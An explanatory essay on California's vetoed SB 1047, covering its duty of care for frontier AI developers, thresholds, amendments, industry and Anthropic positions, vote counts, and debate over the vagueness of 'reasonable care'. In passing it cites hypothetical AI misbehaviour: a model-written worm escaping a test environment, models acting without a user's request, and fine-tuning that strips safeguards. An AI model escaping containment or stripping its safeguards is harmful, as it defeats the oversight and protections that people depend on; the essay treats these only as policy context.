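# Industry objections to a duty of care for frontier AI developers, and the veto of California's SB 1047

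## What would SB 1047 have required of AI developers?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), or SB 1047, addressed the risk that the largest artificial intelligence models might cause a catastrophe or help someone else cause one. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, formally titled the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. The Assembly passed it on 28 August 2024 and the Senate passed it the next day, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, so it never took effect. The bill would have given companies that train such models a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others. It would also have required them to test, document, publish and report enough for outsiders to judge whether they were meeting that duty. Developers, venture investors and some academics opposed the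 bill, and the debate continued over later state laws and, in 2026, in Congress.

### The technical and legal terms

An AI model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. In a modern system, the function consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Developers use a learning algorithm to set the weights rather than writing them by hand, a process the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan describes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The algorithm gives the model an input, such as the first five words of a sentence, compares the model's output with the correct one, and adjusts the weights to make the next attempt slightly more accurate. It repeats this until the outputs reliably match the correct ones. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this whole process takes.

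Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on additional data. Developers use it to add a skill, such as answering legal questions, or to suppress a behaviour, such as giving advice on making weapons. Other people can use it to remove those restraints if they have access to the weights, which depends on how the developer releases the model. Most frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) run on servers that the developer controls, and users reach them through a website or a programming interface. Developers of open-weight models instead post the weights online, where anyone can download, run and modify them, and the developers cannot recall those copies.

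The legal standard in SB 1047 comes from negligence law. Under California's standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 401. Basic Standard of Care* (2025), people are negligent if they do something that a reasonably careful person in their position would not do, or fail to do something that such a person would do. The amount of care required depends on the size of the risk. This duty applies generally in California. Section 1714(a) of the Civil Code, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee cited as existing law in its analysis of the bill, makes people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill". An injured person who sues must prove that each of the usual elements listed by Lawfare is more likely than not: a duty, a breach of it, a causal link and an injury.

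AI developers are already subject to negligence law, which Ramakrishnan considers the only kind of tort liability (civil liability for injuring others) that clearly applies to them. An earlier article by van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, gives the example of researchers who prompt a model to write a computer worm, which then escapes their test environment and damages machines around the world. Their company may well be liable. But there is hardly any case law on general-purpose models, and van der Merwe and colleagues expected that courts in different states might disagree, especially about harm done by a third party who misuses a model. A negligence suit for damages also can't be brought until there has been an injury. SB 1047 would have applied the same standard to what a developer does before anyone is hurt, and would have let the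 state sue over that conduct.

### Which models the bill covered

A model could become a "covered model" in two ways. The first was through its original training, if that used more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million, so at any lower price the dollar threshold was the harder one to reach. The developer would have made a reasonable estimate of the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training. Salaries and data therefore did not count, and a company that owned its chips would have estimated the cost as if it had rented them.

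The second way was by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. Anyone who did this would have created a new covered model and taken on all of a developer's duties for it. A person who spent less on fine-tuning would not have been a developer under the bill, so would have had no duties.

From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have reset the two compute figures every year. It could not have changed the dollar figures, which would have moved only with inflation. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi expected computing to be cheap enough by then that the dollar amounts would be the limits that mattered, in which case the agency could have narrowed the bill's reach but not widened it.

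The duties extended to "covered model derivatives". These included exact copies of a covered model, copies modified by means other than fine-tuning (such as giving the model access to tools), and copies combined with other software. The definition also included some fine-tuned copies, but that clause is oddly drafted. Read literally, it covers a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. On that reading, a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 would not be a derivative. Once 3 × 10^25 operations cost less than $10 million, no fine-tuned copy could meet both conditions until the agency raised the compute figure.

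This was probably unintended. The draft summarised in June in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) had no dollar amount in the clause. The $10 million figure was added in August to protect people who fine-tune models, and it seems to have been included in one definition where it didn't belong. Readers at the time, including thezvi, assumed that the original developer would remain responsible for small fine-tunes. A court might well have agreed, since the bill was to be "liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", but it would have had to settle the question.

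### What counted as a critical harm

SB 1047 targeted "critical harm", a much narrower category than harm in ordinary negligence law. One kind was creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties. Another was a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that causes mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, where the model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it.

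The bill also covered harm caused by a model acting with limited human oversight, if a human who did the same would be guilty of a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The threshold was again mass casualties, which the bill did not quantify, or $500 million in damage. A final category covered other grave harms to public safety and security "of comparable severity".

They then excluded three things:

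- Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. "Elsewhere" did not include other covered models, so a developer could not point to what a rival's model would have told the same user. Nathan Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* (2024), wrote for one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, that a model which pieced together obscure virology papers at an expert's level would fall outside this exclusion, even though the papers were public.
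- Harm from a covered model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the software's ability to do the damage.
- Harm that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable. According to an unsigned guide to the bill, the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, judges would often ask here whether the attacker could have done the same thing without the developer's work.

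The bill does not define "materially enable." Thezvi read it to mean a significant contribution that made a real difference to whether the harm happened.

### Before training

Suppose the bill had become law and, in early 2026, a company called Alder planned a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations, which would cost $150 million at the cloud prices of the time. Alder would be over both limits, and its duties would begin before training started.

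If a developer rented its computers, SB 1047 would have placed duties on the supplier too. These duties would have applied to anyone operating a computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, which is enough to perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days. Once a customer used enough capacity to train a covered model, the operator would have needed procedures for recording who the customer was and how it paid, and for assessing whether it intended to train one. The operator would also have had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's models.

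Alder must first put in place reasonable technical and physical protections against theft, misuse and unsafe modification of the model, including by sophisticated attackers. It must also be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which means halting the training run and every copy of the model that Alder controls, but not copies held by others. If it uses this power, it must consider whether the shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

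Alder's largest task is to write a safety and security protocol, and the bill states its central standard in this requirement. The protocol must set out protections and procedures that, if they work, will satisfy Alder's "duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing" a covered model or derivative that "poses an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm". Alder decides what those protections are. The protocol's requirements must be objective and specific enough for an outsider to check whether Alder has followed them. The protocol must include a testing procedure and explain how the tests account for later modifications, including the removal of safeguards, and for the possibility that someone will use the model to build another model that is dangerous. It must also state when Alder would order a full shutdown and how Alder may change the protocol.

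Alder then puts senior staff in charge of carrying out the protocol as written. It publishes a copy and sends the same copy to the state's Attorney General, redacted only as reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. The Attorney General can ask for the full version. Alder must review the protocol every year and publish any material change within 30 days. Under a catch-all clause, it must also take reasonable care to implement any other appropriate measures to keep its models from posing unreasonable risks.

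### Before release

After training the model, Alder must complete a second set of duties before offering it to the public or using it for anything beyond training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. Until then, its engineers can't use the model to write code for the company's other products, even if no customer has access to it.

Alder first assesses whether the model is reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. It records the tests and their results in enough detail for a third party to repeat the tests, and keeps the record for as long as the model is available plus five years. It takes reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place. It also takes reasonable care to ensure, "to the extent reasonably possible", that people can trace the model's actions, and any resulting critical harm, back to the model.

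If the tests show that the model gives real help with an attack on a power grid, the bill does not automatically forbid release. Alder can add safeguards, test again and weigh the remaining risk. But Alder may not release the model or put it to use if there is still an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative will cause or materially enable a critical harm. This ban depends on whether the risk itself is unreasonable and, unlike the duties around it, does not mention reasonable care.

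The same rules apply whether Alder keeps the model on its own servers or posts the weights. If it posts them, its shutdown duty does not cover copies that others download, but its tests must already have accounted for what those people might do to the model.

### After release

Alder must send the Attorney General a statement of compliance, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior, within 30 days of first releasing or using the model and every year after that. In it, Alder assesses what critical harms the model might cause and how large they could be, estimates the risk that the protocol will prove insufficient even if Alder follows it, and describes how the signing officer checked compliance.

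From 1 January 2026, a developer covered by the bill would also have had to hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor would have seen unredacted material, examined the company's internal controls, and reported any failure to comply. The developer would have had to publish the audit report, with redactions, as it would its safety protocol.

SB 1047 would have required developers to report a safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it, or of having enough facts to reasonably believe it had occurred. Reportable incidents would have included the theft or escape of a model's weights, a model acting on its own without a user's request, a critical failure of the controls on a model, and unauthorised use of a model to cause or materially enable a critical harm. In every case, the event had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so an ordinary malfunction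 would not have qualified.

Other companies are now building on Alder's model. At the prices Alder paid, 3 × 10^25 operations cost $22.5 million. A company that spends $30 million on fine-tuning exceeds both limits for a new covered model and must complete all of these steps itself. One that spends $15 million has made a derivative, for which Alder remains the responsible developer. A hospital supplier that spends $200,000 has no duties, and its copy falls into the drafting gap described earlier. Alder cannot use its terms of service to shift its own liability to any of them, because the bill voided such clauses.

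Throughout, Alder may not stop employees from going to the Attorney General or the state Labor Commissioner, or punish them for doing so, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the safety rules. The same protection applies if they reasonably believe that a model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model is too small for the bill to cover and even if Alder has broken no law. "Employees" includes contractors, corporate officers and unpaid advisers who work on these risks. Alder must also run an anonymous internal channel for complaints and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

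### Who would have enforced it

The Attorney General would have enforced the bill by suing developers in civil court. The court could order a developer to change or stop what it was doing and could award damages. It could also impose a civil penalty for breaking the safety rules, but only if the violation had caused actual harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The bill gave private plaintiffs no new right to sue over those rules, except that an employee could seek an injunction under the whistleblower provisions. It left existing claims, such as negligence, unchanged.

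A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have supervised the Government Operations Agency's work under the bill. The agency would have updated the compute figures, written binding rules for auditors, and issued guidance on preventing unreasonable risks. Developers would have had to consider that guidance, along with industry best practice and the advice of federal standards bodies, but would not have had to follow it.

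If the Attorney General sued Alder, the dispute would most likely come down to whether the company had taken reasonable care. Section 22606(b) gave the court four considerations, which it called "relevant but not conclusive":

1. the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol;
2. how faithfully the developer implemented and followed it;
3. how the protocol compared, both as written and as carried out, with the protocols of companies whose models were about as powerful;
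4. the quality and rigour with which the developer investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm from its model.

Every covered developer would have had to publish its protocol, so both sides would have had the documents for the third comparison, at least in redacted form. Because none of the four was conclusive, Alder could have followed its own protocol fully and still lost if the court found that a reasonable developer would have written a better one.

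## Who opposed and defended the bill, and how was it amended?

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, and by 22 August the Legislature had amended it ten times, producing the version that reached the governor, according to the bill history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The two sets of amendments that mattered most to the dispute were published on 20 June and 19 August. Several of the best-known attacks on the bill came before the August amendments, so they describe provisions that the final text did not contain.

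### The opponents

Venture investors ran the most public campaign against the bill. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that managed $42 billion, launched a website where it claimed the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development" and offered Californians a form letter to send to their representatives. Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, organised a letter from founders warning that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called the jail claim "categorically false" and "a scare tactic", as reported in Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*.

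Both a16z and Y Combinator said they were defending small companies against a bill that would entrench the market leaders. But by July the leaders had objected too. Google opposed the bill unless it was amended, Meta had registered "concerns" and IBM opposed it outright. Transformer noted that a16z and Y Combinator both owned stakes in OpenAI, and that every major AI company either lobbied against the bill or belonged to a trade group that did. Membership is weak evidence of any one company's view, since members often disagree with their trade group. OpenAI made its own position clear in August, when its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that Congress should set such rules.

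Trade groups opposing the bill included TechNet, Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the California Chamber of Commerce. They represented companies that would have owed the new duties, cloud providers that would have had to check their customers, and businesses that use AI. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) told the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 6 August that the bill could "stifle innovation" and harm California's economy.

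Three prominent computer scientists, Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, also opposed the bill, largely because they feared it would harm open-weight models. All three had commercial ties to the industry. Li had co-founded the a16z-backed startup World Labs, Ng ran a venture fund, and LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist.

State Democrats may have found opposition from Democrats in Congress the hardest to dismiss. Zoe Lofgren, who represented part of Silicon Valley and was the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August. She and seven other California members wrote to Newsom on 15 August. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, then called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", which trade groups soon quoted.

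### The supporters

In California, a bill's sponsors are the organisations that propose and campaign for it. SB 1047 had three. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund works on catastrophic risks from AI, and Encode Justice is a youth advocacy group. The third, Economic Security California Action, had a different concern. It complained in *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024) that "Big Tech has run roughshod over safety" for decades.

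The bill's best-known scientific supporters were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award with LeCun for their work on neural networks. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, quotes Hinton as wanting "legislation with real teeth". Elon Musk endorsed the bill on 26 August, though he described the decision as a tough call and his company xAI would probably have been subject to the bill's duties. On 9 September more than a hundred current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI asked Newsom to sign it. These employees stood to gain from the bill's whistleblower protections, and some of them were contradicting their employers.

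Wiener's main argument was that the bill would write into law the safety measures that the largest AI companies had already agreed to in voluntary commitments to the White House. His opponents cited the same commitments as a reason to leave the matter to the federal government.

### What changed, and when

The table gives the date each change appeared in the printed bill. Most of the August changes became public on 15 August, when the Appropriations Committee approved them. The objections come mainly from the California Chamber of Commerce, the Y Combinator letter and a 23 July letter in which Anthropic (2024), the developer of the Claude models, asked for many amendments.

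| Date | What the draft had said | Who objected | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June | A model could escape most duties if its developer showed, before training, that it would not have hazardous capabilities (the limited duty exemption) | California Chamber of Commerce | No exemption; the duties applied to every covered model |
| 20 June | "Full shutdown" reached copies on other companies' computing clusters | California Chamber of Commerce; open-source developers | Shutdown of training, and of copies the developer controls |
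| 19 August | The safety protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | California Chamber of Commerce; Anthropic | "Reasonable care", with a list of factors for courts to weigh |
| 19 August | Developers certified compliance under penalty of perjury | Y Combinator's founders; Anthropic | A signed statement to the Attorney General, without the perjury clause |
| 19 August | A new Frontier Model Division issued guidance and oversaw compliance | Anthropic | No division; the Government Operations Agency took over three of its tasks |
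| 19 August | The state could seek civil penalties before any harm | Anthropic | Penalties only for actual harm or an imminent threat |
| 19 August | Fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations created a new covered model at any price | Anthropic | The fine-tuning also had to cost more than $10 million |
| 19 August | Developers and cloud providers had to publish uniform prices | Startups and larger companies, including Anthropic | Nothing; the requirement disappeared |

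An important earlier amendment changed which models the bill covered. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) analysed a 20 March draft that covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model that a developer could reasonably expect to perform about as well. A small company with an unusually efficient training method could have fallen under the second test. By 5 June, that test had been removed and the $100 million threshold added.

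The March draft called the limited duty exemption a "positive safety determination", which a developer could make only if it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility of hazardous capabilities. The Chamber called the later version a "perpetual catch-22" because a developer has to train a model to test it but, on the Chamber's reading, could not train it before making the determination. That reading was too strong, because the March draft let a developer that could not make the determination train the model anyway if it put safeguards in place and no unreasonable risk remained.

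The Chamber was right, however, that nobody can test a model that does not yet exist. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) agreed that the timing was confusing, but its solution was to abolish the exemption, because it saw little sense in treating models above a certain size as inherently risky and then excusing some of them. Removing the exemption answered the industry objection but also left developers with more duties.

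The jail claim was based on the perjury clause. Perjury requires a statement that the speaker knows to be false, and even the March draft treated a good-faith error about a model's safety as compliance if the developer reported it within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. A founder therefore risked prison under the clause for lying to the state, but not for honestly failing to foresee a misuse. After August, the bill created no new criminal liability, although Calvin noted that existing law on filing false documents with a public agency would still apply.

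The amendments abolished the Frontier Model Division but gave its main tasks to another agency. That agency could make binding rules for auditors, whereas the division would have issued only guidance. The board that was to supervise the division survived and grew from five members to nine.

The $10 million floor did little to solve a problem for the original developer that the Assembly privacy committee had identified in June. Under the 20 June text, Alder would have been responsible for copies of its model until someone else had fine-tuned them with 3 × 10^25 operations, almost a third of the compute needed to train a model at the bill's threshold. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety through that much fine-tuning. It cited OpenAI's statement that 50 to 100 examples are enough to start changing a model's behaviour. That is roughly 200,000 tokens (short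 pieces of text), compared with 13 trillion for the original training of GPT-4, according to a leaked and uncertain figure. After the August amendments, fine-tuning could still change a model's behaviour while using far less compute than the threshold.

### Anthropic's two letters

In its July letter, Anthropic said it did not support the bill as written. It promised support if the Legislature adopted all of the company's proposed amendments, but said it "may or may not" support a bill with only some of them.

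Even so, Anthropic accepted a duty of care, which most of the industry was fighting. In its letter, Anthropic argued that courts would not blame a laptop manufacturer for a terrorist's use of a laptop, because the manufacturer can't realistically prevent it. But a developer, it wrote, can train a model to refuse destructive requests, and therefore owes "a duty to investigate potentially catastrophic downstream uses" and to take reasonable measures against them. Anthropic disputed when the state should be able to enforce such a duty.

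Anthropic wanted the state to enforce the bill mostly after a catastrophe. Under its proposal, developers would have to publish a safety and security protocol, but could choose what went into it. Before any harm occurred, the state could act against a company if it had no protocol, failed to implement it or made false statements about it, or if its model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the quality of the protocol in deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Anthropic's leaders had spent months on its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary protocol of this kind, and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product, so the company doubted that a new agency with no experience of building frontier models would do better.

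The Legislature gave Anthropic a good part of what it wanted. At Anthropic's request, though other critics had asked for some of the same changes, it added the court factors, dropped the Frontier Model Division, limited penalties, and removed the perjury clause and the uniform pricing provision. Anthropic had also proposed a fine-tuning threshold of $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater, and the Legislature adopted the $10 million figure. Anthropic failed to get the customer checks for cloud providers removed or the deadline for reporting incidents extended from 72 hours to 15 days. The Legislature also kept the open-ended category of "comparable" critical harms and most of the whistleblower provisions that Anthropic considered too broad.

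On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the amended bill was "halfway" between its own proposal and the original. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but added, "we are not certain of this". Anthropic did not ask Newsom to sign the bill. It saw most value in making companies adopt protocols and tell the truth about them, since some had none and nothing stopped the others from misleading the public. Its main remaining worries were that courts could issue orders before any harm occurred, and that state guidance, binding audit rules and the reasonable care standard might together still let officials dictate safety practices.

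Anthropic had an interest in this outcome. It already had a protocol, so a law that forced its competitors to write one would have been a greater burden on them. But Anthropic was also volunteering for greater liability if its own models contributed to a disaster, so it is harder to read the letter as simply an attempt to burden rivals.

### Objections that outlived the August amendments

The a16z letter of 2 August, the NVCA letter and Li's *Fortune* article of 6 August, and Lofgren's letter of 7 August all responded to the draft of 3 July. Any complaint in them about perjury, reasonable assurance or the Frontier Model Division was out of date within three weeks, as was the claim that a company could pay a penalty for a paperwork failure that endangered nobody.

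The amendments did not win over the main opponents. In a letter of 19 August, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), members of Congress credited the Legislature with adding "flexibility and clarity" but still found "substantial problems with the underlying construct". In its *Floor Alert* (2024) of 23 August, the California Chamber of Commerce conceded that the changes had touched on perjury and the timing of training, but argued that no amount of clarification could fix the bill.

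Its remaining objections were the ones that applied to the final text:

- developers would answer for misuse by strangers, which would discourage them from releasing open weights;
- "reasonable care" was too vague when applied to speculative risks;
- compute and cost were poor measures of danger;
- the duties would hurt startups and researchers who build on large models, and weaken California's lead in AI;
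- cloud providers would have to collect data on customers and guess their intentions;
- the federal government should set the rules.

Some of the alert's wording did not reflect the amendments. The alert compared developers to engine designers who must "guarantee" that nobody will misuse an engine and are "automatically liable" if somebody does. The final bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee, and excluded harm that the developer had not caused or materially enabled.

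### The votes

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, according to the roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024). Two Republicans voted for it and seven Democrats against. The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments the next day by 30 to 9.

Some sources give other vote counts. *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’* (Ghaffary, 2024) reported 41 Assembly votes in favour. That is a bare majority of the 80 seats, so the count may come from the moment the bill reached the number it needed. Wiener's office announced an Assembly vote of 49 to 15, and its *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* gave the Senate vote as 29 to 9. One switched vote and one late vote would explain both differences, and the Assembly sometimes lets members change a vote after the roll call.

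The Senate first passed the bill on 21 May by 32 to 1. Between then and August, the Legislature removed or softened many of the provisions that industry had attacked, but the number of senators voting no rose from one to nine.

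## Is "reasonable care" too vague a standard to follow?

Almost every duty in SB 1047 depended on the word "reasonable". The final text did not specify how many tests a developer had to run, what result should stop a release, or how expensive a safeguard had to be before a company could omit it. The California Chamber of Commerce, a16z and others argued that nobody could follow such a rule with confidence.

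The complaint has more force for frontier AI than for most industries. A builder can check a beam's strength against a building code, and a surgeon can ask what other surgeons do. In 2024 AI developers had no settled test for whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and only a few companies had written a safety protocol. In its letter of 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) complained that the field had no standardised metrics or benchmarks for safety, which would make the required audits hard for both developers and auditors. A judge or jury would then set the standard after something had gone wrong, when the danger would look more obvious than it had before.

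A company that is unsure what "reasonable care" means has good reason to be more cautious than the law may require, by repeating tests, delaying a release or cancelling it. Andreessen Horowitz accepted that litigation could clarify the terms over time, but worried that developers would hold back in the meantime, during the years when AI development would matter most.

### Complaints that missed the final text

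Some of the complaints about vagueness concerned which software the bill covered. The Foundation for American Innovation's *California’s Push to Regulate AI Goes too Far* (2024), published on 29 May, warned of a "chillingly vague enforcement regime". Its first example was the clause extending the bill to smaller models of "similar general capability". The Legislature removed that clause about a week later. Andreessen Horowitz objected that the definition of artificial intelligence used undefined words such as "outputs", "influence" and "environments", and might cover ordinary tools. That definition stayed in the bill, but Wiener (2024) pointed out in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that the duties applied only to models above the compute and cost thresholds, which ordinary software comes nowhere near.

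After the amendments, a letter from eight organisations, the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), argued that the bill had a new ambiguity. No one could determine the "average market price" used to calculate a model's cost, it said, because cloud providers negotiate prices and discounts with each customer. This is a fair point about a training run that costs close to $100 million, but it makes no difference to one that costs $30 million or $400 million. The bill also accepted the developer's own reasonable assessment of the cost.

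Other critics said the bill demanded certainty, but the draft they were attacking required "reasonable assurance", which "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) collected claims that developers would have to "prove", "guarantee" or "certify" that no possible use of a model would cause a catastrophe. A group of Caltech researchers called this "virtually impossible", and Brookings agreed that it would have been if the bill had required it. Andreessen Horowitz quoted the draft's wording on certainty and made the better complaint that the draft explained only what reasonable assurance was not.

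Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* said that anyone developing a covered model had to affirm that it "does not have a hazardous capability". It left out the words "provide reasonable assurance that", which came just before this phrase in the California Legislature's draft. The quoted passage also concerned the limited duty exemption, which no developer had to claim.

Brookings thought misreadings like these probably helped get "reasonable assurance" removed from the bill. It believed the old standard had likely demanded more care and more confidence in a model's safety, while "reasonable care" has centuries of precedent. The change therefore probably made the bill less rigorous but more predictable. On 27 August the coalition was still arguing that developers could not "certify certain outcomes", a phrase it took from the letter by members of Congress. But the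 final bill's statement of compliance had to include an estimate of the risk that the protocol would fail, so developers would not have been certifying that it would succeed.

### A standard that already applied

Supporters replied that developers already had to take reasonable care, because negligence law applied to them with or without the bill. Wiener made this point to Y Combinator and a16z, and the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* added that the bill gave developers more clarity than tort law does.

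The bill's text supports that claim, since it listed four factors for a court to consider. The developer would have written the protocol itself and could have chosen its own tests and stopping points. It would therefore have known what they were, though it could not have been sure that a court would find them good enough.

Defendants have complained about this uncertainty for almost two centuries. In *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case of 1837, a man built a hayrick near his neighbour's cottages and ignored warnings that it might catch fire. It did, and the fire destroyed the cottages. His lawyers argued that the care of a prudent man was "too uncertain to act upon" and that the jury should have asked only whether he had honestly used his best judgement. The court's answer, reprinted in Open Casebook's *The Modern Negligence Standard*, was that this test would be even vaguer because people's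 judgement varies so much. The same answer applies to a law that would excuse any AI developer who sincerely believed its precautions were adequate.

SB 1047 differed from tort law in one way that favours the critics, however, because the state would not have had to wait for an injury before suing. Wiener wrote that the Attorney General could sue "if and only if" a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed, but the draft at the time allowed penalties without any harm. Brookings said that under the final version the state could sue only once harm was imminent or had occurred, which was true of civil penalties but not of court orders. Reasonable care would therefore have determined when a company may release a product, as well as who pays for an accident. This makes uncertainty about the standard a bigger problem, because a company has to judge whether it has met the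 standard for every model, though most models will never cause a catastrophe.

### Fair notice

Vagueness can also make a law unconstitutional. Under the fair-notice doctrine, which courts derive from the guarantee of due process, the state may not punish people under a law that fails to tell an ordinary person what it forbids. Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047 might be open to challenge on this ground. It cited three decisions for the point:

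- In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside findings against broadcasters because the regulator had changed its indecency policy after the broadcasts.
- In *United States v. Davis* (2019), the Supreme Court struck down part of a criminal statute on the use of guns in violent crimes.
- In *Butcher v. Knudsen* (2022), a federal appeals court found a rule on who must register as a political committee too vague.

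These cases establish the principle, but they involve speech or crime, where courts require the most precision. The closest precedent for a duty of care on businesses is the Third Circuit's *F.T.C. v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp* (2015). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Wyndham, a hotel company, after hackers broke into its systems three times. The statute prohibits "unfair" business practices but doesn't mention computer security, and Wyndham argued that it had no notice of which security measures the law required.

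The Third Circuit had "little trouble" rejecting this argument. A civil law that regulates business fails for lack of notice only if it is "so vague as to be no rule or standard at all". Under the statute, companies had to weigh the likelihood and size of the harm to consumers against the cost of preventing it, which the court found clear enough. The judges acknowledged that there would be borderline cases, but held that a company has no right to a rule precise enough to eliminate them. The company need only be able to foresee that a court could find its conduct unlawful.

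SB 1047 would probably have passed that test. It named the harms it covered and listed factors for courts to consider. The Third Circuit also explained that companies are entitled to much more precise notice when courts defer to an agency's interpretation of the law, but SB 1047 would have left the meaning of reasonable care to the courts, since the Government Operations Agency's safety guidance would not have bound developers.

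The case against Wyndham was easy, though. The FTC alleged that the company had no firewall at critical points in its network and let some users keep factory-set passwords. The agency had published a guidebook in 2007 that advised against many of the practices in the complaint. An AI developer that ran two hundred tests and missed a dangerous capability would have a much better argument. The court noted that the statute affected no constitutional right, and that laws with quasi-criminal penalties may get stricter review. Chamber of Progress argued that computer code is protected speech. If a court agreed that training or releasing a model is speech, it would expect a more precise law than the Third Circuit did.

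The critics could draw more support from the Eleventh Circuit's 2018 decision in *LabMD, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*. LabMD, a medical laboratory, had left a file on about 9,300 people open to users of a file-sharing network. The FTC ordered it to maintain a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal data. The court assumed that LabMD had been negligent but still threw out the order. It imagined a hearing at which an FTC expert testifies that a reasonable programme must include some feature x, and an equally qualified expert for LabMD disagrees. The order would give the judge no basis for deciding which of them was right. If the judge sided with the FTC, the agency could return to demand y and then z, until the court was in effect managing the laboratory.

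Boshell noted in *The LabMD Case and the Evolving Concept of “Reasonable Security”* that the FTC's security orders deliberately relied on evolving industry standards, and that the Eleventh Circuit's ruling put existing orders in doubt. A court could apply the same reasoning to AI safety, where standards are changing faster. But the Eleventh Circuit objected to the wording of an order that carried fines of up to $41,484 a day. It did not hold that a company can escape liability for unreasonable security.

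Its reasoning would have limited what California could ask a court to order. If the state had sued Alder, our imaginary developer, an order to "take reasonable care" would probably have been too vague to enforce, so the state would have had to name the missing test or safeguard. Alder's protocol could have solved much of this problem, because the bill required its terms to be specific enough for an outsider to check, and a court could have ordered Alder to follow them.

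### Working out what is reasonable

The best-known attempt to make reasonable care precise comes from the judge Learned Hand, in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). A barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor in January 1944, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs could have pumped it out and saved it, but the attendant had left twenty-one hours earlier and nobody on board noticed the leak. Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly at fault. He wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if

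B < P × L.

Most precautions reduce a risk without eliminating it, so it is useful to compare a precaution's cost with the expected harm it averts. Suppose Alder is considering a $5 million safeguard against a cyberattack that would do $500 million of damage. If the safeguard cuts the chance of the attack from 2% to 0.5%, it averts 1.5% of $500 million, or $7.5 million, in expected damage. That is more than the safeguard costs, so reasonable care requires it. If the safeguard instead cuts the chance from 0.5% to 0.1%, it averts only $2 million in expected damage, and Alder may leave it out.

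Alder would have to estimate the percentages, because there have been too few AI-enabled catastrophes to calculate how often they happen. Suppose two experts agree that the safeguard would stop three-quarters of such attacks, but one puts the chance of an attack without it at 0.2% and the other at 5%. The first expert's figures give $750,000 of averted harm and the second's give $18.75 million. Two honest, competent experts could therefore disagree about whether Alder is negligent.

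Larger harms make the problem worse. If the damage would be $50 billion, the $5 million safeguard pays for itself if it reduces the chance of an attack by just one hundredth of a percentage point. No existing test of a model could detect a change that small, so a court could justify almost any safeguard by assuming a slightly larger risk.

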